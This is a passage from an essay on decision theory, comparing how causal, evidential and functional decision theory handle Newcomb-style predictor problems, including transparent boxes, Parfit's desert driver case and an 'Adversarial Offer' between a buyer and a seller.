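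That agreement fails in another version, where the researcher copies the agent's original code before the agent gets a chance to change itself so that it would refuse. The researcher will base his prediction on the copy. A follower of CDT regards the copy's decision as independent of its own, so it sees no benefit in changing and, depending on its beliefs, might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. A procedure query would replace the copy's program too, and would show that an agent that makes the change never faces the virus. So a follower of CDT uses procedure queries only when choosing the procedure would physically influence the prediction. Policy-CDT had the same limitation on Monday, after the seller had made her prediction.

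Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects an agent to do, not to how it reasons. An agent can choose what it does even if it can't choose which procedure it runs. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have constructed. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts as a copy of one particular agent does, the outcome depends only on behaviour, but that agent always loses.

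Their answer is less convincing when the agent can see the state. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent sees the million. Agents disposed to do this nearly always find the million, while agents disposed to take both boxes nearly always find an empty box. But an agent that sees the million already knows K, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000.

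Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case from Derek Parfit in which many people have the opposite intuition. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe. After he arrives, paying no longer benefits him, yet many people think he should pay. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that its moral overtones may affect this judgement, since by not paying he would betray someone who saved his life.

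The buyer in the Adversarial Offer doesn't know which box is full, so it can keep its dollar without giving up money it can see. It also doesn't have to change its program or imagine that the seller ran a different one. EDT recommends keeping the dollar, using only the credences the buyer would have after choosing. Someone who thinks procedure queries are irrelevant to choice, and who would take both transparent boxes, can therefore still hold that CDT gives the buyer bad advice.
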